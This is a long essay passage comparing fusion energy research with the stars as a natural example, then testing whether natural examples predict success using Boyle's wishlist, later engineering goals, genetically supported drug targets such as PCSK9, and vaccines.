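In 1938 Hans Bethe and Charles Critchfield worked out a chain of reactions that starts with two protons, the nuclei of ordinary hydrogen, and ends with helium. Bethe and, independently, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker also described a cycle in which carbon acts as a catalyst. The proton chain supplies about 99% of the Sun's energy, though Bethe at first thought that the carbon cycle powered the Sun.

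By then physicists had fused nuclei in the laboratory. In 1934 Mark Oliphant, Paul Harteck and Rutherford fired a beam of nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, at a target containing more deuterium. Each fusion released far more energy than the incoming nucleus had carried. But only a tiny fraction of the nuclei in the beam fused. The rest lost their energy as heat in the target, so the experiment used far more energy than it produced.

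Proof that two nuclei can fuse does not prove that a reactor can work, because nuclei can also collide and bounce off each other. Engineers have to keep those nuclei hot until they collide again, using less energy than the fusing pairs release.

### How a star differs from a reactor

Gravity holds the Sun's fuel together. The Sun has about 330,000 times the mass of the Earth, and its weight squeezes the centre to about 150 times the density of water. A ball of gas needs roughly 8% of the Sun's mass, or some 25,000 Earths, for its centre to get hot enough to keep ordinary hydrogen fusing.

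Engineers use two substitutes for a star's gravity. The first is to hold the fuel in a magnetic field. At fusion temperatures a gas becomes a plasma, a mixture of loose nuclei and electrons, and these charged particles spiral around magnetic field lines. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber whose magnets bend the field lines into closed loops, so that the plasma mostly stays off the walls. The second is to crush a small capsule of fuel so quickly that it fuses before it can fly apart. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, does this by firing 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder a few millimetres across. The beams fill the cylinder with X-rays, which compress the capsule inside.

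The fuel is different too. Two protons that meet in the Sun cannot simply stick together, because a nucleus of only two protons is unstable. They form deuterium only if one turns into a neutron during the instant they are in contact. That change depends on the weak nuclear force, which acts very slowly compared with the length of the encounter, so an average proton at the Sun's centre takes about nine billion years to fuse in this way. The deuterium then fuses with another proton within seconds.

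This step is too slow for a reactor, so most designs skip it by starting with deuterium and tritium, an even heavier, radioactive form of hydrogen. These already contain the neutrons needed to make helium. A deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus fuse through the strong nuclear force, producing a helium nucleus and a spare neutron. At the temperature of the Sun's core, a pair of these nuclei would react more than 10²⁰ times as fast as a pair of protons.

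Even with the better fuel, a reactor has to be much hotter than the Sun's centre, which is at about 15 million degrees Celsius. Reactor designs need 100 million or more. The plasma in a tokamak is several hundred thousand times thinner than air and holds its heat for seconds at best, so each pair of nuclei must be much more likely to react. Most of the X-rays that a thin plasma gives off also escape at once, whereas the Sun's interior traps them. Laser capsules reach similar temperatures. In a NIF experiment described by Qubit's *A Földön valaha látott legfényesebb röntgensugarakat sikerült előállítani egy amerikai fúziós kísérletben* (2026), the fuel burned at about 144 million degrees.

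The Sun is also a very feeble source of power for its size. Standard models give about 276 watts per cubic metre at its centre. One gigawatt of heat, enough for a smallish power station, would need

1,000,000,000 ÷ 276 ≈ 3.6 million cubic metres

of this material, a cube 154 metres on a side weighing about 540 million tonnes. And 276 is the peak value. The inner quarter of the Sun's radius, which produces nearly all of the power, averages about 17 watts per cubic metre, and at that rate the gigawatt needs almost 60 million cubic metres. Kilogram for kilogram, a resting person gives off several hundred times more heat than the centre of the Sun.

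ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, should produce 500 megawatts from 840 cubic metres of plasma, or about 600,000 watts per cubic metre. That is more than two thousand times the power density at the Sun's centre. A reactor that copied the Sun's core exactly would produce too little power for its size to be useful, so a practical reactor needs a much higher power density than the natural example.

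### The Lawson criterion

John Lawson, an engineer at the British atomic laboratory at Harwell, worked out in 1955 how well a reactor has to hold its heat. The calculation is short. Suppose each cubic metre of plasma contains n nuclei, half deuterium and half tritium, and the same number of electrons. The number of possible pairs is n/2 × n/2, or n²/4. Let ⟨σv⟩ stand for how readily a pair reacts, which depends on the temperature T. About four fifths of the energy leaves with the neutron, which has no charge and flies straight out. The helium nucleus keeps the rest, Eα, and can heat the plasma. So

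heating = ¼ × n² × ⟨σv⟩ × Eα

The heat stored in the plasma is 3nT. The confinement time τ is the stored heat divided by the rate at which the plasma loses it, so

loss = 3nT ÷ τ

The plasma keeps itself hot, a condition called ignition, when heating is at least as large as loss. Rearranging, and then multiplying both sides by T, gives

n × T × τ ≥ 12T² ÷ (⟨σv⟩ × Eα)

The left-hand side is the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. Physicists measure plasma temperature in thousands of electronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees. At 15 keV, ⟨σv⟩ is about 2.7 × 10⁻²² cubic metres per second and Eα is 3,500 keV, so the triple product has to reach about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. Between about 10 and 20 keV, ⟨σv⟩ grows roughly as T², so the required value hardly changes. This makes the triple product a convenient measure of progress.

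This simple version leaves out the energy that escapes as X-rays, and a plant need not always reach ignition. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, point out that Lawson himself required an energy gain of 2 for a "useful" reactor. They also warn that temperature cannot be traded against the other two factors. For example, a NIF shot in August 2017 reached a triple product of 1.7 × 10²² at 4.5 keV and returned 3% of the laser energy, while one in August 2021 had a slightly lower triple product but reached 10.9 keV and returned 69%.

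A star meets Lawson's condition by being big. Heat leaks out of it by a random walk, as atoms absorb radiation and re-emit it in a new direction, and the time this takes grows as the square of the distance. Eddington compared a star to a sieve that holds radiation back only for a while, and said that it was harder to explain how a star keeps its heat in than how the heat gets out. Dividing the heat stored in the Sun by the rate at which it shines gives about 20 million years. This is a good estimate of the Sun's confinement time, although Kelvin was wrong to take it as the Sun's age.

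The table compares the Sun's centre with the two kinds of machine. The solar figures are rough, and the machine figures come from Wurzel and Hsu.

| | Centre of the Sun | ITER, projected | NIF, August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Ordinary hydrogen | Deuterium and tritium | Deuterium and tritium |
| What holds it | Gravity | Magnetic fields | Its own inertia |
| Temperature | 15 million °C | 230 million °C | 126 million °C |
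| Nuclei per cubic metre | 4 × 10³¹ | 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10³¹ |
| Confinement time | 20 million years | 3.7 seconds | 0.09 billionths of a second |
| Triple product (keV·s/m³) | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10²² |

The Sun's triple product is about 10²⁵ times what deuterium-tritium fusion requires. The Sun needs such a large value because its fuel reacts so slowly. Engineers cannot rely on size as the Sun does, so they need a faster-reacting fuel, higher temperatures, and either strong magnets or violent compression.

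### The hydrogen bomb

On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded a device called Mike on a Pacific atoll. It released as much energy as about ten million tons of TNT, some from deuterium fusion and most from uranium split by the fusion neutrons. People thus released fusion energy on a large scale before anyone had detected the solar neutrinos that would directly confirm that the Sun runs on fusion.

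Mike was much more like a power station than the Sun is. People built it on Earth with fuel they could obtain, and the fusion fuel released far more energy than it took to ignite. Mike proved that people could release a large amount of fusion energy. But it needed an atomic bomb to set it off, and a power station has to release its energy in amounts that a building can withstand.

One could in principle run a power station on hydrogen bombs. In the 1970s American researchers studied a scheme called PACER, which would have exploded small ones in a steam-filled underground cavity and used the steam to drive turbines. A 50-kiloton explosion releases enough heat to supply a gigawatt for nearly two and a half days, so a continuous gigawatt of heat would have taken about 150 bombs a year. Nobody built it, but the obstacles were cost, safety and the prospect of a civilian industry making hundreds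 of thermonuclear weapons, which are unrelated to whether fusion works.

The hydrogen bomb, unlike the Sun, gave fusion researchers a template. In the bomb, X-rays from an atomic explosion compress a separate charge of fusion fuel. NIF compresses its fuel the same way, using a laser to produce X-rays inside a metal cylinder. Physicists at Livermore began working towards laser ignition in the 1960s. In the 1980s American weapons scientists imploded small capsules with X-rays from underground nuclear tests, and reported that this settled the basic feasibility of high gain. Researchers therefore knew from a human demonstration that a capsule would burn if driven hard enough, but Livermore's first shot to release more energy than the laser delivered came decades later, on 5 December 2022 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2025).

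### Did the stars constrain fusion research?

As far as one can tell from the history, the stars contributed very little to the design of fusion machines. They showed that a plasma can fuse steadily and heat itself while it does. But physicists chose deuterium and tritium as fuel from measurements made with accelerators, and the stars did not supply a way to hold the plasma. The nearest thing to a direct influence was the astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer, who invented one of the first magnetic machines in 1951 and named it the stellarator. Unlike a star, it held its plasma with coils of wire.

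The Sun's enormous size is good evidence against copying the Sun, but weak evidence about machines that use another fuel and another force to hold it. In nature, ordinary hydrogen sustains fusion only in bodies with at least 25,000 times the Earth's mass, but that limit applies to one fuel held together by gravity. Some objects too small to be stars, with about 4,000 times the Earth's mass, fuse the little deuterium they contain for a while and then stop. A sceptic who concluded from the mass of stars that a machine that fits in a building could never sustain fusion would be making a mistake similar to LeConte's about flight.

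Most of the work on controlled fusion has gone into problems that the example of the stars doesn't help solve. Gravity pulls a star inwards from every side, and if a normal star's core gets too hot, it expands and cools. A plasma held by a magnetic field doesn't regulate itself in this way. It can kink, bulge and escape within a fraction of a second, and turbulence carries heat to its edge much faster than simple theory predicts. Neutrons from the fusion of deuterium and tritium also strike the structure around a reactor and slowly weaken it, a problem the Sun avoids because it has no wall. Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years and hardly exists in nature, so a power station would have to make its own from lithium.

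Early forecasters underestimated the difficulty. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, opening a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted controlled fusion within two decades. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their ZETA machine had produced neutrons, and the laboratory's director, John Cockcroft, said he was 90% certain they came from fusion in the hot plasma. Within months his colleagues found that he was wrong. Wurzel and Hsu's tables list ZETA's 1957 triple product as 9 × 10¹⁴, a few million times too low.

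Progress after that was fast for a time. The triple product reached 2 × 10¹⁶ in the Soviet T-3 tokamak in 1969 and 7.9 × 10²⁰ in the American TFTR in February 1995, doubling about every twenty months. Someone who treated it as the key variable and extrapolated this trend would have expected ignition before 2000. No tokamak has beaten TFTR's figure since. The next step needed a much larger and more expensive machine, and governments have taken decades to agree on ITER and build it. A 1976 American plan had projected a demonstration plant around 1990 if spending was very high and none at all if it stayed flat, and actual spending never came near the plan's higher figures.

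Lack of funding fairly explains why some of these forecasts failed. It doesn't explain the failures of Bhabha's forecast and ZETA, though, because in the 1950s nobody knew how hard plasmas would be to control. By contrast, physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and had a reactor running in Chicago four years later, although nobody then knew of any natural reactor. Neutrons trigger fission at room temperature, so nobody had to confine a hot plasma. The difficulty of the engineering explains the timing of fission and fusion far better than whether anyone knew of a natural example.

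### Where fusion stands at the end of 2026

NIF is still the only machine to have produced more fusion energy than it delivered to its fuel. Wurzel and Hsu list eight such shots up to April 2025. The best gave 8.6 megajoules from about 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.1. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, gives the laser energy as 2.05 megajoules and the gain as 4.2. On 25 November 2026, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, still gave 8.6 megajoules as the record.

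The improvement came from changing how a small amount of tungsten is distributed in the capsule's carbon shell. The tungsten shields the fuel from X-rays that would heat it too early. In older capsules it sat in a layer with sharp edges, and simulations suggested that those edges help shell material mix into the fuel, which cools it. In the new capsules the tungsten concentration rises and falls smoothly. In two experiments, these capsules produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the nearest comparable shot with the old design.

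These gains count only the energy of the light that reaches the target. NIF's lasers use far more energy than that in electricity, about 300 megajoules a shot according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023) gives a figure of more than 300 to 400 megajoules. If the record shot took about as much electricity, its fusion energy was 2 to 3% of that, before any loss in turning heat into electricity. The share is this low partly because the government built NIF for nuclear weapons research, which did not require it to be efficient.

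A power station would need a better laser and much better targets. Physics World's *National Ignition Facility’s ignition milestone sparks fresh push for laser fusion* quotes Riccardo Betti of the University of Rochester, who thinks that modern lasers could turn 20% of their electricity into light, compared with 0.5% for NIF, but that a plant would still need a gain of at least 50 to 100. Suppose the gain is 50 and the plant turns 40% of the heat into electricity. Each unit of electricity fed to the laser then returns 0.2 × 50 × 0.4 = 4 units, so the laser uses a quarter of the output. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Inertial Fusion Energy* describes a plant that would use about 600 targets a minute. NIF fires about once a day, and even a record shot every day would average only a hundred watts. Its targets cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, while a plant could afford a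 few tens of cents per target.

NIF has been running below full power. Brunton, its director, reported in February 2026 that damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit of 1.9 megajoules on the laser's energy. He expected an upgrade to 2.6 megajoules to begin operating in 2032, with fusion yields above 30 megajoules.

The Joint European Torus in England still holds the record gain for a tokamak, 0.63, which it reached in 1997 with 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating. In October 2023 it set the record for fusion energy from a single experiment, 69 megajoules, at a gain of 0.37.

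Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects its SPARC tokamak to be the next machine to get more energy out than goes in. SPARC uses new superconductors that produce much stronger magnetic fields, so it can be far smaller than ITER. The density, temperature and confinement time that Wurzel and Hsu list for SPARC multiply to a triple product of about 6 × 10²¹, close to ITER's. Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026) set out the company's case in August 2026. In September the company's chief science officer said that SPARC was nearly complete and would switch on in 2027 (Khaleej Times, *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura*, 2026). In 2021 the company was aiming for net energy by 2025.

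ITER received the last of the nine sectors of its vacuum vessel in October, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Workers lowered the seventh of nine modules into place on 25 and 26 November, and the last two should follow by the middle of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). Assembly is ahead of the current schedule, but that schedule has already been delayed. 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* gives 2034 for the first operation and 2039 for deuterium and tritium, four years later than the 2016 plan. Some of the delay came from ordinary engineering problems. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* describes cracks in cooling pipes, caused by chlorine left over from silver plating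 combined with stress from bending and welding, which led ITER to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe.

No fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than it consumed, and ITER has no turbines to generate any. Commonwealth Fusion Systems nevertheless plans to connect a plant in Virginia to the grid in the early 2030s, and another American company, Helion, has promised electricity to Microsoft by 2028. ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, says that connecting a fusion plant to the grid will "never" happen within the next five to ten years, according to Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă*, a Romanian account of *Financial Times* reporting. The companies need to raise money and Bécoulet works for a rival project, so both sides have a stake in the question. His view seems more likely to be right, because Commonwealth's SPARC has yet to make its first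 plasma, and a power station has to run for months at a time, breed its own tritium and sell electricity at a price people will pay.

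## How well natural examples have predicted success in other fields

Flight and fusion are too few cases to show whether goals with a natural example generally do better than goals without one. We need a larger sample, but people usually collect one in a way that makes it useless for the comparison.

Most lists of inventions with a counterpart in nature come from looking back at successes. Velcro is a favourite, because the Swiss engineer George de Mestral got the idea from burrs that stuck to his dog. Failed attempts to copy nature are much harder to remember, since nobody sells the result. People also find natural counterparts after the invention. Sonar often appears on these lists beside bats, but engineers were detecting submarines by their echoes in 1918, about twenty years before Donald Griffin and Robert Galambos showed that bats find their way by echo.

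People also tend to leave perpetual motion and similar failures off the list because they see them as fantasies. This distorts the comparison in the opposite direction, making goals without a natural example look more achievable than they are. Because of these two habits, it is hard to tell even which way a casual list is biased.

### Robert Boyle's wishes

A better sample would be goals that somebody wrote down before knowing how they would turn out. Robert Boyle, a founder of modern chemistry and of the Royal Society, made such a list in the 1660s. The Royal Society (2010) published a transcript of its 24 items, which range from "The Prolongation of Life" to varnishes that give off perfume when rubbed.

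Ferlier (2018) reports that Boyle largely copied his list of wishes from one by Francis Bacon, who died in 1626, so many of the wishes were already decades old. This does little harm to the sample, since Bacon didn't know the outcomes either. A more serious problem is that the Society put the list on show in 2010 because it seemed so prescient, and would probably have left a list of failures in the archive. The overall success rate is therefore likely to be too high, though this gives no obvious advantage to wishes with a natural example.

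The table sorts the wishes by outcome and by whether people in the 1660s could have pointed to a natural example. Such examples include fish living under water, a few people growing to an enormous size, children growing a second set of teeth, opium dulling pain, and thyme smelling when rubbed. A wish counts as met if people can now do roughly what Boyle asked for at a bearable cost. It counts as partly met if they can do only a weaker version, or if something else now serves the same purpose. Question marks show the most doubtful placings.

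| Outcome | Natural example known (14 wishes) | None known (10 wishes) |
|---|---|---|
| Met | **6:** flying; staying and working under water; faster growth from seed (?); light, hard armour (?); drugs for pain, sleep and mood; varnish perfumed by rubbing | **2:** parabolic and hyperbolic lenses (?); finding longitude |
| Partly met | **6:** longer life; recovering marks of youth; gigantic size; pleasing dreams; great strength and agility; perpetual light | **6:** transmuting metals; malleable glass; transmuting species; a universal solvent; pendulums at sea and in watches; a ship for all winds that cannot sink (?) |
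| Not met | **2:** swimming like a fish by training alone; needing little sleep | **2:** curing wounds at a distance; curing diseases at a distance or by transplantation (?) |

People have fully met 6 of the 14 wishes with a natural example (43%) and 2 of the 10 without one (20%). This is weak evidence that natural examples predict success, because if they made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would still occur by chance about 23% of the time. Counting partly met wishes as successes nearly closes the gap, with 12 of 14 (86%) against 8 of 10 (80%).

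The result also depends on a few doubtful classifications. Shells are light and hard, but none of them stops a musket ball. The natural example for faster growth from seed is only that some plants sprout sooner than others. Counting these two wishes as having no natural example leaves 4 of 12 met in each group, and the gap disappears. The lens of the eye, however, isn't part of a sphere, so it could count as a natural example of the shaped lenses Boyle wanted. Changing only that classification widens the gap to 7 of 15 with a natural example against 1 of 9 without.

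Boyle's words can mislead a modern reader too. In the Royal Society's 2010 press release *Robert Boyle's astonishing scientific wishlist*, the exhibition's spokesperson, Jonathan Ashmore, counted the cure of diseases by transplantation as achieved. He meant modern transplants, but physicians in Boyle's day used the word for moving a disease from the patient into an animal or plant, which nobody can do. Another of Boyle's wishes, the cure of wounds at a distance, probably refers to a treatment of the time in which the healer put a powder on the bandage or the weapon.

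Whether the transmutation of metals has been achieved depends on what counts as success, which Boyle didn't specify. In 1941 physicists at Harvard turned mercury into gold by bombarding it with neutrons, but an alchemist would hardly have called that success, because they made only a trace and it was radioactive.

The blog post *A wishlist of scientific breakthroughs by Robert Boyle* takes a generous view, saying that people have achieved almost everything on the list in some fashion. But if nearly every wish counts as a success, we can't use the list to learn which features of a wish predict success.

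Boyle used natural examples as evidence that some of his wishes were possible. He wrote that freedom from much sleep was "exemplify'd" by the effects of tea and by "what happens in Mad-Men". He cited a fungus to support the wish for pleasing dreams, and the strength of "frantick" and epileptic people to support the wish for great strength. He offered such evidence for no other wishes, and none of these three has been fully met. Modern stimulants still only postpone the need for sleep, as tea did in Boyle's time.

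Nothing in Boyle's list suggests that natural examples make success come sooner. The two wishes without a natural example that people have fulfilled were both fulfilled early. John Hadley showed the Royal Society a telescope with a parabolic mirror in 1721 (if a metal mirror counts as one of Boyle's "glasses"), and John Harrison's sea clock solved the longitude problem in the 1760s. Among the wishes with natural examples, people first flew, in a balloon, in 1783. Divers began to work freely under water in the nineteenth century, and coatings that release perfume when scratched date from the 1960s.

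Money is a likely reason why the longitude problem was solved early. In 1714 the British government offered up to £20,000 for a method of finding longitude, with smaller sums for less accurate methods. Boyle had proposed similar funding in a second list, described by Ferlier, which asks the public to pay for "hopeful experiments" and for a reward for "Approximations". Nobody offered a comparable prize for perfumed varnish, which was also on the first list. Since the first list doesn't record how hard people tried, we can't use it to separate the effect of a natural example from the effect of effort.

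### Goals set since Boyle's time

It is easier to tell when more recent goals were set and achieved. The next table is a casual list of well-known goals, so it cannot give a success rate, but it can show how widely the time from setting a goal to achieving it varies.

| Goal | Natural example | Posed | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing nitrogen from air for fertiliser | Soil bacteria; lightning | 1898, William Crookes | 1913, first Haber-Bosch factory |
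| Making diamond | Diamonds in the ground | 1797, when Smithson Tennant showed that diamond is carbon | 1954, General Electric |
| Making fuel from sunlight, water and air (artificial photosynthesis) | Leaves | 1912, Giacomo Ciamician | Open at a competitive price |
| A machine that builds a complete copy of itself | Living cells | 1948, John von Neumann | Open |
| Molecular manufacturing: building products by placing molecules one by one | Living cells | 1981, Eric Drexler | Open |
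| Nuclear chain reaction | None known at the time | 1933, Leo Szilard | 1942, Chicago |
| Laser | None known at the time | 1958, Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes | 1960, Theodore Maiman |
| Space elevator | None | 1960, Yuri Artsutanov | Open |

Nitrogen fixation and diamond both had excellent natural examples, but nitrogen fixation took 15 years and diamond took more than 150. Chemists knew from 1797 that diamond was ordinary carbon in another form, but they could not make it until they could hold something like 50,000 atmospheres of pressure at well over 1,000 °C, as the Earth does at depths below about 140 kilometres. Several people claimed success in the nineteenth century and were almost certainly wrong. The Swedish company ASEA made diamonds in 1953, a year before General Electric, but kept quiet about it.

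The living cell is the natural example for two of the open goals. A bacterium can build a full copy of itself from simple chemicals in under an hour. Engineers' best-known attempt at a self-copying machine, the RepRap 3D printer of 2008, prints many of its own plastic parts, but people have to supply the motors and electronics and assemble it.

Drexler, an American engineer, based part of his argument for molecular manufacturing on the cell, whose ribosomes assemble proteins from smaller molecules in an exact order. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley disputed this in an exchange of letters in Chemical & Engineering News in 2003. Smalley argued that if Drexler's machines worked like enzymes and ribosomes, they would need water and could make only the sort of thing that living things make, which excludes steel and silicon chips. Drexler replied that his machines would not be biological.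 The cell therefore proves that molecular assembly of proteins is possible, and the dispute is about whether it proves anything about other materials. Smalley seems right on this narrow point, since no cell builds a computer chip, though this doesn't show that a machine couldn't.

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had no natural example to go on when he thought of a nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. He reasoned that if a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, the process would sustain itself. Uranium fission turned out to be suitable, and in the spring of 1939 teams in Paris and New York found that each fission released more than one neutron on average. This was a better reason to expect success than most natural examples could have been, because the teams had measured the material they were going to use.

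Natural examples of the nuclear reactor and the laser were found only after people had built both. In 1972 French analysts noticed that uranium from Oklo, in Gabon, contained slightly less of the fissile isotope uranium-235 than all other known natural uranium. About two billion years ago, the ore had run as a reactor, on and off, for hundreds of thousands of years. Uranium-235 made up around 3% of natural uranium then, compared with 0.7% now, and groundwater slowed the neutrons enough to keep the reaction going. In 1981, two decades after Maiman built the first laser, astronomers reported that carbon dioxide high in the atmosphere of Mars amplifies infrared light as a laser does. The lack of a known natural example may only mean that nobody has looked in the right place, so it is fairly weak evidence that a technology is impossible.

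### Genetic evidence for new drugs

Medicine provides many more cases, because drug companies start thousands of programmes and the progress of each is recorded. Only about 10% of the programmes that reach clinical trials end in an approved drug. Most drugs act on a particular protein, called the target. Human genetics can sometimes provide a natural example for a drug, because some people are born with a gene that makes less of the target than usual. If they also get less of the disease, they already have the effect the company hopes its drug will produce.

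In a 2015 paper in Nature Genetics, Matthew Nelson and colleagues examined whether genetic evidence predicts a drug's success. They checked whether genetic research had linked each drug's target to the disease the drug was for. According to *Human genetics as a model for target validation*, the share of target-disease pairs with a genetic link rose from 2% among drugs not yet in human trials to 8.2% among approved drugs. Nelson's team estimated that a genetic link roughly doubles the rate of success.

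Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, repeated the exercise with a decade more of data. They took 29,476 pairs of target and disease from a commercial database of drug programmes added since 2000, and compared them with 81,939 links between genes and human traits. A pair had genetic support if researchers had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one, and 2,166 pairs (7.3%) qualified. Their main measure was

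relative success = P(approval, with support) ÷ P(approval, without support)

for programmes that had entered phase I, the first stage of human trials. The answer was 2.6. If 9% of unsupported programmes succeeded, for example, the figure for supported ones would be about 23%, so most drugs with genetic support would still fail.

The details suggest that genetic evidence does help predict which drugs will succeed. The advantage was greatest in phases II and III, which test whether a drug works, and smallest in phase I, which mainly tests whether it is safe. It was 3.7-fold for evidence from diseases caused by a fault in a single gene, where researchers can be most confident about which gene matters. Genome-wide association studies scan the DNA of many thousands of people for variants that are more common in those with a disease. Evidence from these studies was more predictive when researchers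 were more confident about which gene was responsible.

The ratio could mislead in several ways, including through reverse causation. A successful drug may lead geneticists to study its target, and the link they find then looks like a prediction. Genome-wide studies are less prone to this because they search the whole genome at once, and *Human genetics as a model for target validation* reports that Nelson and colleagues still found a ratio of 1.8 using those studies alone.

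Another possible explanation is that some branches of medicine have both more genetic research and diseases that are easier to treat. Minikel and colleagues found that fields with more genetic support had higher success rates overall. But when they looked at 17 fields separately, the ratio was above 1 in nearly all of them and above 2 in 11, so differences between fields can't explain the whole effect.

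Most of the genetic support for drug targets was discovered after the drug programmes had begun, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Estimates of how much genetic support improves a drug's chance of approval therefore describe drugs that happened to have it. Companies that set out to follow genetic leads might do better or worse. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* makes this point about the earlier studies. In *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, King, Davis and Degner (2019) tested whether the evidence also predicted later outcomes. They found that it did for single-gene diseases, where the causal gene is clear. This is encouraging, but it covers only the strongest kind of evidence.

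It is also unclear how closely these figures measure natural examples. Many of the genetic links show only that a gene is involved in a disease. Minikel and colleagues did not record whether more or less of the protein is harmful, so some of the drugs they count as supported may act in the wrong direction. The figure of 2.6 combines data from people protected by a genetic variant, who are natural examples of what the drug should do, with data from people made ill by one, who are evidence about the cause. The results also depend heavily on how genetic support is defined. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* puts the share of recently approved drugs with human genetic support at about 60%, compared with 8.2% in the 2015 analysis.

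Even good genetic evidence rarely leads to a drug. In type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues counted 19 genes with single-gene evidence, and approved drugs targeted 4 of them (21%). Approved drugs targeted 1 of the 217 genes (0.46%) known before 2020 only from genome-wide studies. When companies began from a genetic finding, an average of 13 years passed before the first trial and 21 before approval. The natural example raises the odds of success for a drug that already exists and is ready to test, but it is much weaker evidence that chemists can make one.

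### How a rare gene led to a cholesterol drug

The usual example is a protein called PCSK9. Liver cells remove LDL, the harmful form of cholesterol, from the blood using receptors on their surface. PCSK9 attaches to these receptors and causes the cell to destroy them, so a person with more PCSK9 has fewer receptors and more LDL. In 2003 researchers in France found families with very high cholesterol whose PCSK9 was overactive.

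Mutations that disable the PCSK9 gene were a more useful discovery than those that make it overactive. Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and colleagues in Dallas found that about 2% of African Americans carried a disabled copy. In 2006 they reported that, over 15 years, these carriers had 88% less coronary heart disease than other people, and their LDL was 28% lower on average. Another team found a healthy woman with two faulty copies and hardly any LDL.

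People born with little or no PCSK9 showed that less of the protein goes with less heart disease, and that a person can live well with almost none. A company normally needs years of trials to learn these two things. Regulators approved the first two drugs that block PCSK9 in 2015, only 12 years after French researchers linked its gene to inherited high cholesterol.

Drugs that block PCSK9 reduced heart disease, as the genetic evidence predicted, but by a smaller amount. In a trial of 27,564 patients published in 2017, the PCSK9 drug evolocumab lowered LDL by 59% and reduced heart attacks, strokes and related events by 15% over about two years. People with the protective gene variants had lower LDL from birth, while the trial patients were mostly in their sixties and already had diseased arteries. The effect of a lifelong natural difference can therefore be larger than that of a few years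 of treatment. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* calls PCSK9 an outlier, so its results should not be used to predict how well drugs for other targets will work.

A related drug shows what can go wrong when the natural example is of the wrong thing. Some Japanese families lack a protein called CETP and have a great deal of HDL, the "good" cholesterol. Pfizer's torcetrapib blocked CETP and raised HDL by about 70%, but in 2006 the company stopped the main trial because more patients were dying on the drug than without it. The families proved that blocking CETP raises HDL. Whether they had less heart disease was in dispute all along, and that was the result the company needed. (The drug also raised blood pressure, which may have been a fault of that particular molecule.)

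### Natural immunity and vaccines

Vaccine researchers also argue from nature. If people recover from an infection and don't catch it again, the human immune system can defeat the germ and remember it, and a vaccine only has to provoke the same response without the illness. The evidence can be very strong, as it was for measles. In 1846 the Danish physician Peter Panum studied a measles epidemic in the Faroe Islands, which had been free of the disease since 1781. Old people who had caught it 65 years earlier did not catch it again. A measles vaccine followed in 1963, after researchers had learned to grow the virus.

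In 2020 Anthony Fauci, then head of the American government's institute for infectious diseases, said he was cautiously optimistic about a COVID-19 vaccine because most people recovered from the disease. Regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. Immunity after infection fades, and the vaccines' protection against catching the virus faded too, so the natural example was also a fair guide to their limits.

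HIV offers vaccine developers almost no natural example of recovery to copy. The virus inserts its genes into the DNA of immune cells, where it can lie hidden for decades, and the immune system almost never clears it. In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the American health secretary, said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than forty years later there is still no licensed vaccine. The best result came from a trial in Thailand in 2009, in which vaccinated people had about 31% fewer infections. Later trials have found no protection. Fewer than one infected person in a hundred keeps the virus at very low levels without drugs. Doctors have reported a couple of patients in whom they could find no intact virus, but such cases are too rare for researchers to learn from them how to produce the effect.

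Around 1% of people of northern European descent are highly resistant to HIV because they inherit two broken copies of the gene for CCR5, a protein that most strains of the virus need to enter a cell. Researchers discovered this natural example in 1996, and it led to maraviroc, a drug approved in 2007 that blocks CCR5. It also led to the first cure that same year, when doctors in Berlin treated an HIV patient's leukaemia with bone marrow from a donor who had two broken copies of the gene.

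The body's response to an infection has not always predicted whether researchers could make a vaccine. People who recover from tetanus do not become immune, because the amount of toxin that causes the disease is too small to trigger a protective immune response, but the vaccine works extremely well. Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, so Louis Pasteur had no group of recovered patients to show that people could become immune before he first used his vaccine on a person in 1885. Conversely, about a quarter of people infected with hepatitis C clear the virus without treatment, and there is still no vaccine, although researchers identified the virus in 1989.

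Natural immunity is a useful but imperfect guide to whether a vaccine can work. The tetanus and rabies vaccines succeed where natural infection usually fails to produce immunity. The tetanus vaccine gives a larger dose of toxin, in disabled form, than an infection does, and the rabies vaccine acts before the virus reaches the brain. An HIV vaccine would also have to produce better immunity than natural infection does, which is a good reason to expect it to take longer but doesn't show that it is impossible.

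### "Ambitious but feasible" technologies

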